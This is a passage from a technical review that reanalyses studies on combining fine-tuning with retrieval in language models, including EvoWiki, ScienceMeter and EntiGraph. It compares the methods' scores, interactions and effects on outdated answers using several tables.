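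Synergy in the stricter sense, a positive interaction, appears only for evolved facts. If we treat the four scores as separate samples, the standard error of each interaction is about 2.2 points. Llama's interaction of +6.66 on evolved facts is three times that and Mistral's +4.41 is twice that, while the other four interactions are within about one standard error of zero. If the gains from fine-tuning and retrieval had added up, Llama would have scored about 50 on evolved facts with both, but it scored 57.

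Evolved facts also concern better-known people than the other facts do, so the results don't by themselves show that fine-tuning is especially good at helping a model accept changes. These people's Wikipedia pages average about 42,800 views, compared with 16,300 for stable facts and 24,000 for uncharted ones. Tang and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved a model's learning of new facts more for obscure people than for famous ones.

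The kind of training matters even more. These are Llama's single-hop scores with retrieval after each kind:

| Training | Stable | Evolved | Uncharted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.90 | 48.99 | 72.69 |
| Continued pretraining | 77.70 | 44.05 | 71.45 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.85 | 57.22 | 78.85 |
| Continued pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning | 79.64 | 49.74 | 75.51 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then continued pretraining | 76.02 | 47.27 | 73.13 |

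Continued pretraining lowered the score on evolved facts by 4.9 points, about two and a half standard errors, and its interaction with retrieval on those facts was −6.81. Training on questions and answers written from the same pages raised the score by 8.2 points, so the two forms of the same material produced scores 13 points apart. Mistral's score on evolved facts barely changed after continued pretraining, from 52.43 to 52.88, so the drop isn't universal. But training on plain text didn't help either model much when retrieval was available.

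The last two rows vary the order of training, which the early studies never did with everything else fixed. With no documents in the prompt, fine-tuning before continued pretraining worked best, scoring 10.25 on evolved facts against 8.75 for the opposite order. This agrees with *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024), where training on questions alone before a mixture of questions and documents raised accuracy from 45.4 to 48.1 percent. The proposed explanation is that a model stores documents in a more usable form if it has already practised answering questions.

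With retrieval, the ranking reverses, and finishing with questions and answers scored 2.4 to 3.6 points higher on all three kinds of single-hop fact. With gold context, it scored 4.8 points higher on evolved facts (79.66 against 74.87). The model trained in the order that led it to store the most facts was therefore worse at using text in the prompt. On multi-hop questions with retrieval, the two orders scored within a point of each other.

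### Multi-hop questions: a weaker case for synergy

Tang and colleagues report a "synergistic effect" from combining fine-tuning with retrieval, "particularly on multi-hop questions". Compared with their baseline of retrieval on an untuned model, fine-tuning adds 2.4 to 4.7 points on these questions for Llama and 5.2 to 8.8 for Mistral. Llama's multi-hop gains, though, are smaller than its single-hop gains and look large only relative to its low starting scores.

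The comparison also leaves out fine-tuning without retrieval, which is a strong alternative on these questions. The last column below is the combination's score minus the score of the better single method.

| | Neither | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both | Both, minus the better single method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stable | 22.17 | 24.41 | 19.37 | 24.02 | −0.39 |
| Llama, evolved | 13.99 | 17.34 | 17.85 | 20.22 | +2.37 |
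| Llama, uncharted | 17.90 | 20.59 | 21.42 | 24.84 | +3.42 |
| Mistral, stable | 23.12 | 33.62 | 22.17 | 30.99 | −2.63 |
| Mistral, evolved | 15.76 | 21.62 | 19.11 | 24.27 | +2.65 |
| Mistral, uncharted | 18.89 | 27.53 | 23.57 | 29.29 | +1.76 |

The combination wins for both models on evolved and uncharted facts. The margins are one to two and a half standard errors, so no single one is very convincing, but they all favor the combination. It loses on stable facts. Llama's loss is about 9 questions out of 2,323, effectively a tie, and Mistral's is just under two standard errors.

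A clearer case is the Llama version given supervised fine-tuning and then continued pretraining. With nothing added to the prompt, it scored 28.84 on stable multi-hop questions, the highest score of any Llama version without gold context. Adding retrieved documents lowered its score to 24.97, a drop of about three standard errors.

Retrieval hurts here because it finds only part of the information the question needs. A search for the Zadorina question will probably return Zadorina's biography but nothing about the Soviet Union. An untuned model may well know that Russia followed the Soviet Union, but fifteen chunks about athletes don't help it recall that. Tang and colleagues also attribute the loss to irrelevant text that interferes with what the model already knows. The model knows less about evolved and uncharted facts, so retrieved text can add more there and has less existing knowledge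 to interfere with.

The interactions are small and mixed, ranging from −2.92 for Mistral on uncharted facts to +2.41 for Llama on stable ones. The Llama value is positive because retrieval lowered the fine-tuned model's score by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.8 for the untuned model. Since retrieval lowered both scores, a developer would do better in this case to use fine-tuning alone.

The multi-hop questions don't consistently test whether a model can combine facts. Tang and colleagues mention that some three-hop questions need only two steps. Untuned Llama with no documents also scores higher on evolved multi-hop questions (13.99) than on evolved single-hop ones (6.96), probably because many of the chains end in a common answer, such as a country, that a model can guess.

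### What fine-tuning adds to retrieval

If the gain came mainly from stored facts making up for failed searches, as Tang and colleagues suggest, it should mostly disappear with gold context. For single-hop questions, it doesn't:

| | Points fine-tuning adds with retrieval | Points fine-tuning adds with gold context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, stable | +4.95 | +5.23 |
| Llama, evolved | +8.23 | +5.54 |
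| Llama, uncharted | +6.16 | +5.82 |
| Mistral, stable | +7.30 | +3.75 |
| Mistral, evolved | +9.35 | +8.30 |
| Mistral, uncharted | +4.15 | +6.43 |

Averaged over the six rows, fine-tuning adds 6.7 points with retrieval and 5.8 with gold context, so only about one point of the average gain depends on search being imperfect. Even Llama's largest gap between the two conditions, on evolved facts, is about one standard error. The multi-hop results fit the explanation no better, since fine-tuning helps Llama about equally in both conditions and helps Mistral more with gold context (10 to 13 points) than with retrieval (5 to 9).

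Fine-tuning also seems to have stored too few facts in the weights to explain the gain with retrieval. On evolved single-hop questions, it gave Llama 21 more correct answers closed-book (from 93 to 114) and 110 more with retrieval (from 655 to 765). Stored facts could account for those 110 only if retrieval had failed, before fine-tuning, on nearly all of the 114 questions that the fine-tuned model could answer unaided.

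Stored knowledge is a useful backup only if the model uses it at the right times, and untuned Llama did this badly. In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues prompted it to check its retrieval-based answers against its stored knowledge and correct them. Its score fell from 48.99 to 35.98 on evolved facts and from 77.90 to 60.42 on stable ones.

Better answer format is a more likely source of much of the gain. With gold context, fine-tuned Mistral scored 85.86 on evolved single-hop questions and 89.07 on uncharted ones, while GPT-4o, a far larger model with no extra training, scored 82.80 and 86.52. It is more plausible that half a million short answers taught the 7-billion-parameter Mistral to write answers in the form the scoring program accepts than that they made it better than GPT-4o at understanding a single sentence.

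A comparison with DeepSeek-V3, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, points in the same direction. With retrieval and no training, DeepSeek-V3 scored 82.32, 58.41 and 79.91 on stable, evolved and uncharted single-hop questions, almost the same as fine-tuned Llama. On multi-hop questions, where finding and phrasing an answer isn't enough, it was ahead of fine-tuned Llama by 8 to 12 points. (The published closed-book scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 match in all seven figures, presumably because of a copying mistake, so they are best ignored.)

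The scoring rule is exact match, but Tang and colleagues' description leaves it unclear whether the whole response must equal a reference answer or only contain it. When fine-tuned Llama was asked without documents which award Greg Moriarty received, it correctly named Officer of the Order of Australia, then added a second honour and kept generating text. That response would count as correct only if containing the answer is enough. Under either rule, fine-tuning could raise the score without improving the model's knowledge, by teaching it to be brief if the whole response must match or to list several possibilities if it need only contain the answer.

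On multiple-choice tests, where phrasing matters little, the benefit largely disappears. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of the Qwen3 model on exam questions without documents, then tested them on other questions with documents that supported the right answer. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 60.7 to 49.7 percent for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and from 85.6 to 83.5 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Only the largest model (14 billion) improved, from 85.4 to 86.6 percent. The training set was much smaller than EvoWiki's and didn't teach the tested facts, so the comparison is loose. Still, the results make it unlikely that training a model to answer questions without documents generally improves its ability to read them.

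Knowledge in the weights could still contribute in ways that closed-book scores don't measure. Tang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning raised the probability Llama gave to the first token of the right answer far more than continued pretraining did. Weakly learning "Warner Classics" might not be enough for the model to produce the name unaided, but it could help the model choose that name from several labels in the retrieved text. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) also suggests that models store more than their answers show. It examines cases in which a model has stored both the old and the new version of a fact but gives the old one by default. Putting a date at the start of the prompt produced the newer fact in 61 to 81 percent of these cases.

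However, a change in answer format could also raise the probability of the first token. And if new knowledge were the main source of the gain, uncharted facts should benefit more than stable ones, which the models could have learned in their original training. With retrieval, fine-tuning adds only slightly more on uncharted facts than on stable ones for Llama (6.2 points against 5.0), and clearly less for Mistral (4.2 against 7.3).

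Tang and colleagues didn't run an unrelated-documents control, which would separate these explanations by training a copy of Llama on 552,000 questions about other people's pages. If that copy gained 5 or 6 points with gold context, practice at answering would explain most of the improvement.

### Did training reduce outdated answers?

For evolved single-hop questions, Tang and colleagues also report a second score that counts both current and outdated answers as correct. Subtracting the main score from it gives the share of questions on which the model gave an outdated answer and not the current one. This difference, the *outdated-answer gap*, is a rough measure of how often the model uses old information instead of new.

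| | Current answer | Current or outdated answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, closed-book | 6.96 | 24.61 | 17.7 |
| Llama, retrieval | 48.99 | 72.70 | 23.7 |
| Llama, retrieval and supervised fine-tuning | 57.22 | 79.36 | 22.1 |
| Llama, retrieval and continued pretraining | 44.05 | 73.00 | 29.0 |
| Llama, gold context | 75.24 | 83.47 | 8.2 |
| Mistral, retrieval | 52.43 | 74.05 | 21.6 |
| Mistral, retrieval and supervised fine-tuning | 61.78 | 78.98 | 17.2 |
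| Mistral, retrieval and continued pretraining | 52.88 | 75.69 | 22.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced Llama's gap by only 1.6 points, or 21 questions, which is about one standard error. Most of Llama's 8.2-point gain in current answers came from a drop in responses that matched no accepted answer, old or new. This is another sign that Llama mainly got better at producing acceptable answers rather than at preferring new facts to old ones. Mistral's gap fell by 4.4 points, which is nearly three standard errors and almost half its total gain, so fine-tuning seems to have reduced the number of outdated answers in that model.

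Both results are better than earlier work would suggest. Neither model kept giving its old answers after training on half a million questions without passages, although the declining reliance on the prompt that Goyal and colleagues described might have led both to do so.

Continued pretraining had a different effect on Llama. The score that accepts both old and new answers stayed almost the same, 73.00 against 72.70, but the gap widened by 5.2 points. Llama gave an accepted answer about as often, but more of those answers were out of date, which accounts for the whole loss on evolved facts.

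Outdated answers can come from the weights or from the prompt. *KARLA* (2026) describes models that ignore an updated value in the prompt and revert to the memorised one. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a Vietnamese test set, cites evidence that old documents in a collection distract models from current information. EvoWiki's evolved facts come from up-to-date pages, but an up-to-date biography also covers the past. Even the gold context for Ashley Neal's current occupations begins "Retired from football", and the outdated answer is "association football player".

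The weights can't be the only source of outdated answers. Untuned Llama gave an outdated answer to 236 of the 1,337 questions with no documents and to 317 with retrieval, so for at least 81 questions it did so only with retrieval. The smaller gap with gold context, 8.2 points instead of 23.7, fits this, since one well-chosen sentence contains much less history than fifteen chunks.

Supervised fine-tuning widened Llama's closed-book gap from 17.7 to 19.6 points and Mistral's from 14.1 to 19.5. Continued pretraining widened both gaps by nearly as much. Training on current pages made the models more likely to give outdated answers as well as current ones, probably because the pages contain both.

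After continued pretraining, Llama's gap with gold context also widened, from 8.2 to 12.4 points. Search can't explain that increase, because the prompt contained the same sentence before and after training. Either the old facts had become stronger in the weights, or training on plain text had made Llama worse at following the instruction to use the latest context. Mistral's gap with gold context narrowed slightly after the same training, from 6.4 to 4.9 points, so the problem may be specific to Llama.

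## ScienceMeter: no gain over prompting alone in the larger model

In *ScienceMeter*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) followed up EvoWiki's positive result by trying the same combination on scientific findings, where it did worse. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which EvoWiki also used, and the larger OLMo 2 32B. Instead of running a search, they put the relevant paper's abstract directly into the prompt, and training the model as well added nothing. They conclude that a large enough model gets what it needs from the prompt, while smaller models still need training. Their results support the claim about large models better than the claim about smaller ones.

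### Three papers on each topic

The test covers ten fields, including computer science, medicine, materials science and education. The researchers collected papers from before the models' cutoff date (December 2023), then newer papers that cite them. This gave 5,148 *triplets*, each with an earlier paper from October 2022 to September 2023, a new one from March to November 2024, and a later one from December 2024 or January 2025. In one triplet, all three papers are about microglia, a type of immune cell in the brain. The model has to learn the new paper. The later paper represents future research, so no update includes it.

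GPT-4o wrote 30,888 claims of about 15 words each, two for each paper, one that the paper supports and one that it doesn't. Wang and colleagues label the second kind "refute", although the paper need not contradict it. Doctoral students checked a sample and found that the paper did support 17 percent of the "refute" claims in computer science and 12 percent in biology. As a further check, 50 computer scientists supplied claims from their own papers, and Llama's scores after training were similar on those.

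The test has two tasks. In *claim judgment*, the model sees a claim and a paper's title and must say whether the paper can substantiate every detail. In *claim generation*, it sees only the title and must state the paper's main claim, which GPT-4o then checks against the abstract. For the later papers, the model doesn't see the title and must instead judge whether the claim is correct or write a claim about the paper's subject.

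### How confidence enters the scores

A response counts as *correct* only if it is accurate and confident. A confident but inaccurate response is *incorrect*, and any response without confidence is *unknown*, even if it is accurate. In claim judgment, confidence is decided by a majority vote of three tests: whether the model responds that it needs no more information, whether it gives the same answer to three paraphrases of the question, and whether GPT-4o rates its wording as confident. Claim generation uses only the first test.

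The three measures compare each response with what the same model produced before the update. *Preservation* is the share of correct responses about earlier papers that stay correct. *Acquisition* concerns the new papers:

$$\text{acquisition} = \frac{\text{number that go from unknown to correct}}{\text{number that were unknown before}}$$

*Projection* is the same fraction for the later papers. If the original model is unsure about 60 claims from new papers and the updated model gets 30 of them right with confidence, acquisition is 50 percent. The fraction excludes claims that the original model got confidently wrong, so correcting them doesn't raise the score.

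An untreated model by definition scores 100 on preservation and 0 on the other two measures, so the interaction between the methods is uninformative here. For Llama in claim generation, for example, the acquisition scores of the two methods used alone already add up to more than 140 percent.

### Five ways to update a model

The researchers split the new papers into a training set and a test set and scored only the test set. Three of the five updates change the weights, using LoRA adapters:

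- Continued pretraining runs through the test abstracts once, as plain text.
- What Wang and colleagues call *instruction tuning* starts with continued pretraining on the abstracts of both sets. Supervised fine-tuning follows, with questions about the training set only.
- *Pre-instruction-tuning*, the method from *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, reverses the order. The code that Wang and colleagues released starts with the questions and abstracts from the training set and ends with the test abstracts.

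The fourth update, prompting, leaves the weights unchanged and adds the new paper's abstract to the prompt. The fifth, the combined arm, applies instruction tuning and then prompts the trained model with the abstract.

ScienceMeter tested the effect of adding weak training to a very good prompt. In the combined arm, the model trained on each tested abstract only once, and none of its training questions were about the tested papers. By comparison, EvoWiki's supervised fine-tuning used about 37 questions per tested page.

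### The scores

These are the main results, which cover computer science, in percent. The differences in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

| | Instruction tuning | Prompting | Both | Both, minus prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgment: preservation | 86.3 | 68.6 | 69.9 | +1.3 |
| Llama, judgment: acquisition | 38.9 | 43.2 | 41.8 | −1.4 |
| Llama, judgment: projection | 24.1 | 48.3 | 44.9 | −3.4 |
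| Llama, generation: preservation | 72.2 | 14.4 | 12.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama, generation: acquisition | 56.1 | 84.4 | 76.0 | −8.4 |
| Llama, generation: projection | 29.4 | 23.5 | 17.6 | −5.9 |
| OLMo, judgment: preservation | 89.5 | 99.1 | 96.1 | −3.0 |
| OLMo, judgment: acquisition | 20.3 | 57.7 | 46.6 | −11.1 |
| OLMo, judgment: projection | 13.8 | 35.3 | 33.3 | −2.0 |
| OLMo, generation: preservation | 85.8 | 42.9 | 41.7 | −1.2 |
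| OLMo, generation: acquisition | 67.7 | 79.3 | 80.5 | +1.2 |
| OLMo, generation: projection | 18.9 | 37.6 | 30.4 | −7.2 |

The combined arm scores below prompting alone in ten of the twelve rows, five for each model. It beats both single methods only once, for OLMo's acquisition in claim generation.

Many of these differences are tiny. Wang and colleagues give percentages, but most of the counts behind them can be worked out. Llama's projection scores in claim generation, for instance, are all multiples of one seventeenth, so they probably rest on 17 responses. On that basis, four of Llama's six differences are one response each, and another is two responses. OLMo's drop in preservation from 99.1% to 96.1% is about 3 claims out of 104, and its gain in acquisition from 79.3% to 80.5% is 4 responses out of 334.

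Two differences deserve more weight. Llama's acquisition in claim generation fell from about 221 of 262 responses to 199, a drop of 2.4 standard errors if we treat the scores as separate samples. OLMo's acquisition in claim judgment fell by 11.1 points, though we can't tell from the percentages how many claims that represents. So there is no sign that training helps when the prompt already contains the right abstract, and there is some evidence that it hurts.

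### Knowledge or confidence?

Training caused OLMo's largest loss, an 11-point drop in its acquisition score in claim judgment, mostly by lowering its confidence. Nearly 8 of those points came from claims on which its confidence was now low, and only about 3.5 from claims it now got confidently wrong. The 3-point drop in preservation came entirely from lower confidence. Training seems to have left OLMo able to use the abstract but less likely to pass the confidence tests. A developer who cares only about right answers might see a much smaller loss.

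Confidence can also make training look more effective than it is. In claim generation without the abstract, all three kinds of training gave OLMo acquisition scores of about 68 percent and left no responses in the unknown category. Three different procedures, each with one pass over the test abstracts, are unlikely to have taught the model the same large share of new findings. More likely, OLMo could already write a passable claim from many of the titles, and training only stopped it from responding that it needed more information. The title of the new paper on microglia, for example, includes much of the main finding, that these cells produce a variety of molecules that support neurons.

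The projection scores in claim judgment have a similar problem, because a model that confidently answers every yes-or-no question will get about half of them right by luck. With the new abstract in its prompt, OLMo was confidently right on 35 percent of the later claims it had been unsure about and confidently wrong on 49 percent. Its projection score is still more than double its score after instruction tuning, which left OLMo unsure about most of these claims.

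### Old papers, with the wrong abstract in the prompt

The prompt always contains the new paper's abstract, even when the question is about the earlier paper on the same topic. This explains the very low preservation scores in claim generation (14.4 percent for Llama and 42.9 percent for OLMo), where the model has to state the earlier paper's main claim. Most of the failures were confident wrong answers, and many of them probably repeated the new paper's finding.

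That isn't forgetting, because prompting doesn't change the weights and the old answers come back as soon as the abstract is removed. An answer lost through training stays lost, at least while the adapter is attached. ScienceMeter scores both as failures of preservation, but for prompting it measures how easily a related but wrong document misleads the model. A working search system would often do better, since it could find the earlier paper by the title given in the question.

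### Does the smaller model need training?

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to "diminishing returns from training" in a model capable enough to use its prompt well. If that were the reason, the combination should help the less capable model, but adding training to prompting lowered the average over the six rows by 3.3 points for Llama and 3.9 for OLMo. OLMo also had plenty of room to improve on its 57.7 percent acquisition in claim judgment, but training lowered that score.

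ScienceMeter instead argues for training smaller models by comparing training with prompting. Prompting beat the average of the three training methods on preservation in claim judgment by about 11 percent for OLMo, but fell short of it by about 11 percent for Llama. In claim generation, prompting did far worse than training on preservation in both models. But it beat instruction tuning on acquisition in both models and both tasks. With prompting, Llama's acquisition score in claim generation was 84.4 percent, higher than OLMo's 79.3 percent, so the smaller model can clearly use an abstract.

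The best evidence for their view comes from pre-instruction-tuning, which they didn't combine with prompting. It gave Llama an acquisition score of 64.2 percent in claim judgment, or about 43 claims out of 67, compared with 29 claims for prompting. Llama did strangely badly with the abstract in its prompt, getting more of these claims confidently wrong (34) than right. Perhaps it gave the same verdict on most claims whatever the abstract contained, and training on questions corrected this. However, the same training cut preservation to 59.0 percent.

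ScienceMeter also suggests that larger models are better at filtering out irrelevant text. OLMo did keep more of its old answers than Llama when the prompt contained the wrong abstract, and *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports that longer, noisier contexts hurt small models most. In that study, fine-tuning helped models cope with partly irrelevant text. This is a better reason to train a small model than any in ScienceMeter. But *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) found larger models more susceptible to retrieval errors, because retrieved text often overrode what they could recall correctly.

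### What two models can show about size

Llama and OLMo differ in size, developer, training data and how readily they express confidence, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but only to test instruction tuning in materials science. Running it with the abstract in the prompt would have given a much cleaner comparison with the 32-billion-parameter version.

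ScienceMeter used materials science to test whether a model already adapted to a field learns new findings more easily. HoneyBee, a 7-billion-parameter model adapted to materials science, had an acquisition score of 18.2 percent, compared with 15.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.9 for the small OLMo. Its preservation score was lower than Llama's, at 62.6 percent compared with 72.0. HoneyBee is built on a much older Llama model, which may hide some benefit of the specialised training.

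Better evidence on size comes from families of similar models. Among the twelve models that Soudani and colleagues tested are five versions of Flan-T5. With the right paragraph in the prompt, fine-tuning changed their scores by these amounts, averaged over the three question sets:

| Flan-T5 version | Parameters | Points added by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 million | +16.0 |
| Base | 250 million | +1.0 |
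| Large | 780 million | +4.3 |
| XL | 3 billion | +2.6 |
| XXL | 11.3 billion | +2.1 |

The smallest model gains far more than the rest, but the gains don't decline steadily above that size, and the largest model still gains a little. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model in ScienceMeter, would count as a large one here. It also gained from supervised fine-tuning in EvoWiki, even with gold context, so its size can't be why training failed to help it in ScienceMeter. The type of training and the scoring method are more likely reasons.

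Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, tested one model family, Qwen2.5, at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 75 short invented news items, such as a new record for the 100 metres, and 375 multiple-choice questions about their consequences. The two smallest models, up to 1.5 billion parameters, struggled even with the news item in the prompt, while models of 3 billion and above did well. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found a similar weakness in the smaller of two Gemini models, which did worse on some tests with the whole dataset in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning.

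These results support the idea that small models make poorer use of a prompt, but they don't show that larger models learn less from training. In *New News*, larger models learned more than smaller ones when trained on questions and answers they had written about the news, and in mathematics and coding they came close to their scores with the news in the prompt. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found about the same proportional benefit from extra examples in Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, although it measured prediction loss, not the learning of new facts. Separating the effect of a model's size from the effect of what it has already learned requires a series of models built in the same way, as in the controlled scaling study described later.

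Park and colleagues also found an effect that could explain ScienceMeter's losses even if model size played no part. As a model learned a news item through training, it sometimes got worse at answering questions when that item was in the prompt. They call this the "curse of overexposure" and saw it in most of their training runs, though accuracy often recovered with longer training. They suspect that repeated exposure damages the mechanism a model uses to take information from its prompt. ScienceMeter's models trained on each test abstract only once, so overexposure to the abstracts seems unlikely, but the four passes over questions may have had a similar effect.

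### No failed searches to make up for

ScienceMeter doesn't test the most obvious reason to combine fine-tuning with retrieval, which is that facts learned in training can make up for a document the search missed. For every question about a new paper, the prompt includes that paper's abstract. In *StreamingQA*, and for Llama 3 in the experiments by Soudani and colleagues, the benefit of training also nearly disappeared when the model had the right text.

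ScienceMeter doesn't test whether training on a paper helps when the prompt contains the wrong document. Its questions about earlier papers come with the wrong document, but the training was on the new papers. A suitable test would ask about one new paper with the abstract of another in the prompt. An untrained model would have little more than the title to work from, while a trained one might still produce the finding from its weights.

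## Training on many rewritings of a document, then retrieving it: EntiGraph

ScienceMeter's models trained on each tested abstract only once, so the training may have been too weak to add anything to a good prompt. EntiGraph uses a much stronger method, in which a language model writes a large amount of new text about each source document and a second model trains on that text. The trained model performs nearly as well without documents in its prompt as retrieval does, so it is a better test of whether well-learned facts still help a model that can look them up.

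### Why one pass over a document teaches so little

A small set of documents usually states each fact once or twice, in one wording. The early tests suggested that models need many wordings. In one known failure, the *reversal curse*, a model trained on "Ana Lindqvist is the director of the Harbour Museum" may be unable to complete "The director of the Harbour Museum is".

*Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on 23 invented companies, so that no model could already know the answers. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the companies' documents raised its closed-book score from 0 to only 4.2 percent. Training with 100 rephrasings of each document raised it to 17.7 percent.

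Part of the problem is that a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this with the capitals of fictional countries in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. ("Retrieve" in the title means recall from the weights; the experiment involves no search.) They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other trained on the same facts written as statements and in four more forms, including "Capital of A: B." and a question with its answer. In the second stage, both copies trained identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

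These are the scores on the new facts, in percent correct:

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| "The capital city of X is" | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9 | 16.5 |

Only the first of these request forms appeared in the training. The first copy had clearly learned the new capitals, but it never produced one after "- Capital of X:", even with four times as much second-stage training. When the researchers replaced the model's internal state just before the answer with the state that "The capital of X is" produces, the score rose from zero to 96.3 percent.

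In the first stage, the second copy had mostly gained practice at responding to different requests. Practising on currencies instead of capitals still gave 90.0 percent on the list form, and practising on capitals assigned to the wrong countries gave 63.9 percent. Rewording the statements helped much less. When the researchers put 5 percent of the new facts into other request forms, the score on the remaining facts rose to 38.1 percent, but the same amount of paraphrased statements gave 0.3 percent. This may be one reason EvoWiki's models gained more from questions and answers than from plain text.

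The effect is probably weaker in models that have already seen many kinds of request. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scored 60.3 percent on the list form without the extra practice. The experiment also used isolated, artificial facts, which are simpler than the contents of a real document.

### From 1.3 million tokens to 455 million

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, introduced EntiGraph, and Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation, gives a fuller account. The source is 265 articles and short books, including science fiction and journalism, from a reading test called QuALITY. They contain 1.3 million tokens in total. The method has three steps:

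1. GPT-4 reads a document and lists its entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. GPT-4 receives the document again with two or three of those entities and writes about how they relate in that document. It repeats this for many pairs and triplets.
3. Llama 3 8B goes through continued pretraining on all the resulting text, twice, with some general pretraining text mixed in to limit forgetting.

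For the museum's press releases, the second step might produce one passage about Lindqvist and the new wing and another about the new wing and a donor. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so there are many combinations to write about, while repeated paraphrasing repeats the same content. EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the length of the source.

Yang's explanation is that EntiGraph's text helps, even though it is supposed to contain only what the source supports, because it puts together facts that the source states separately. Suppose one passage connects Lindqvist with the museum and another connects the museum with a lawsuit. A model that memorises only the connections it reads will never learn from these passages how Lindqvist relates to the lawsuit, but EntiGraph may select Lindqvist and the lawsuit as a pair and write out the connection.

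Yang turns this idea into a simplified mathematical model. At each step, the generator picks two entities at random and, if a chain of statements in the source joins them, writes out the connections along the chain. After $t$ steps, the share of all pairs that the trained model knows is approximately

$$p + C\left(1 - \sum_{k} \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of pairs that the source connects directly, and $C$ depends on how many pairs a chain can join. The formula groups the pairs by how quickly the generator reaches them, with $\mu(k)$ as the share in group $k$ and $a_k$ as that group's rate. Knowledge grows quickly at first, then roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, and finally levels off because the generator has written out every connection it can reach. This curve fits the measured scores closely, but it is flexible enough that the fit is only weak evidence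 for the explanation.

The generated text could also contain errors. In a sample of 150 sentences, the researchers judged 53 percent to be subjective, and the source supported 94 percent of the rest.

### Closed-book results

The test has 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Every question names the article and its author, so it is clear which article the question is about even when the model isn't given the text. Llama 3 8B scored 39.49 percent before training and 56.22 percent after. GPT-4 scored 51.30 percent without the articles.

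Training Llama on the original 265 texts alone lowered its score. Training on paraphrases helped, but the score rose more slowly with the amount of text than it did with EntiGraph, and the researchers stopped paraphrasing at 38 million tokens.

The improvement doesn't depend on using GPT-4 to generate the text. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 334 million tokens by the same method, the trained model's scores were lower but rose at the same rate and still ended above GPT-4's closed-book score. A smaller test on 15 lecture transcripts also showed a gain, from 48.26 to 53.87 percent, but didn't include retrieval.

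### The combination wins, but the gains mostly overlap

In the retrieval test, Yang searched the original articles with embeddings and used a reranker to choose the best chunks. Yang tuned the settings separately for the model with and without the extra training.

| | No documents in the prompt | Retrieved documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.49 | 60.35 |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph text | 56.22 | 62.60 |

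Training alone gained 16.73 points and retrieval alone gained 20.86, so training provided 80 percent of the improvement that retrieval did. The combination has the highest score, 2.25 points above retrieval alone. That lead is about 2.2 standard errors if we treat the scores as separate samples, so it is probably real. The interaction is strongly negative:

$$62.60 - 56.22 - 60.35 + 39.49 = -14.48$$

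Training raised the score by 16.73 points when the model had no documents but by only 2.25 points when it had them, a gain about 87 percent smaller. Some overlap is inevitable, as the first worked example showed, but if the two methods had corrected questions independently, the combination would have scored about 71. They probably tended to correct the same questions. A detail that the article states plainly is easy both to learn and to find, while an 8-billion-parameter model may fail to answer a question about a character's motives with either method. Even GPT-3.5, with the entire article in its prompt, scored only 72.60.

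Retrieval had unusually good conditions here, which makes this a hard test for adding training. For 99.63 percent of the questions, the reranker's top eight chunks included at least one from the right article, leaving only about 17 questions on which stored facts could make up for a missing article. But because the articles average about 5,000 tokens, those chunks could still have missed the passage with the answer. Yang didn't test Llama with the full article or the exact passage, so we can't tell whether the extra 2.25 points came from supplying facts the chunks missed or from better reading.

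The experiment also doesn't show how the combination would work on other collections. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (2025) tested EntiGraph on news questions that require information from several articles. EntiGraph's benefit levelled off or reversed once the generated text exceeded 1.5 times the length of the source, because the method relates entities only within a single document.

Nor do the facts in QuALITY's stories change, so EntiGraph's result says little about how deeply learned facts behave when newer documents contradict them.

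### Later tests with retrieval

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, developed a stronger method and tested it with retrieval. They found that when a model was trained on only one kind of generated text, including EntiGraph's, its performance stopped improving before it matched retrieval. Their method trains on a mix of rewritten documents and question-answer pairs with explanations, in equal amounts. They also had the generator focus each rewrite on a particular question, which made the documents more varied.

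The table shows their results, in percent correct, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on QuALITY, LongHealth (medical documents) and FinanceBench (company filings).

| | Training | Retrieval | Both | Both, minus the better single method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Llama | 68.2 | 65.3 | 69.7 | +1.5 |
| QuALITY, Qwen | 70.1 | 69.2 | 73.6 | +3.5 |
| LongHealth, Llama | 71.2 | 70.0 | 80.3 | +9.1 |
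| LongHealth, Qwen | 76.7 | 73.7 | 82.3 | +5.6 |
| FinanceBench, Llama | 52.6 | 48.0 | 54.3 | +1.7 |
| FinanceBench, Qwen | 55.5 | 58.8 | 60.2 | +1.4 |

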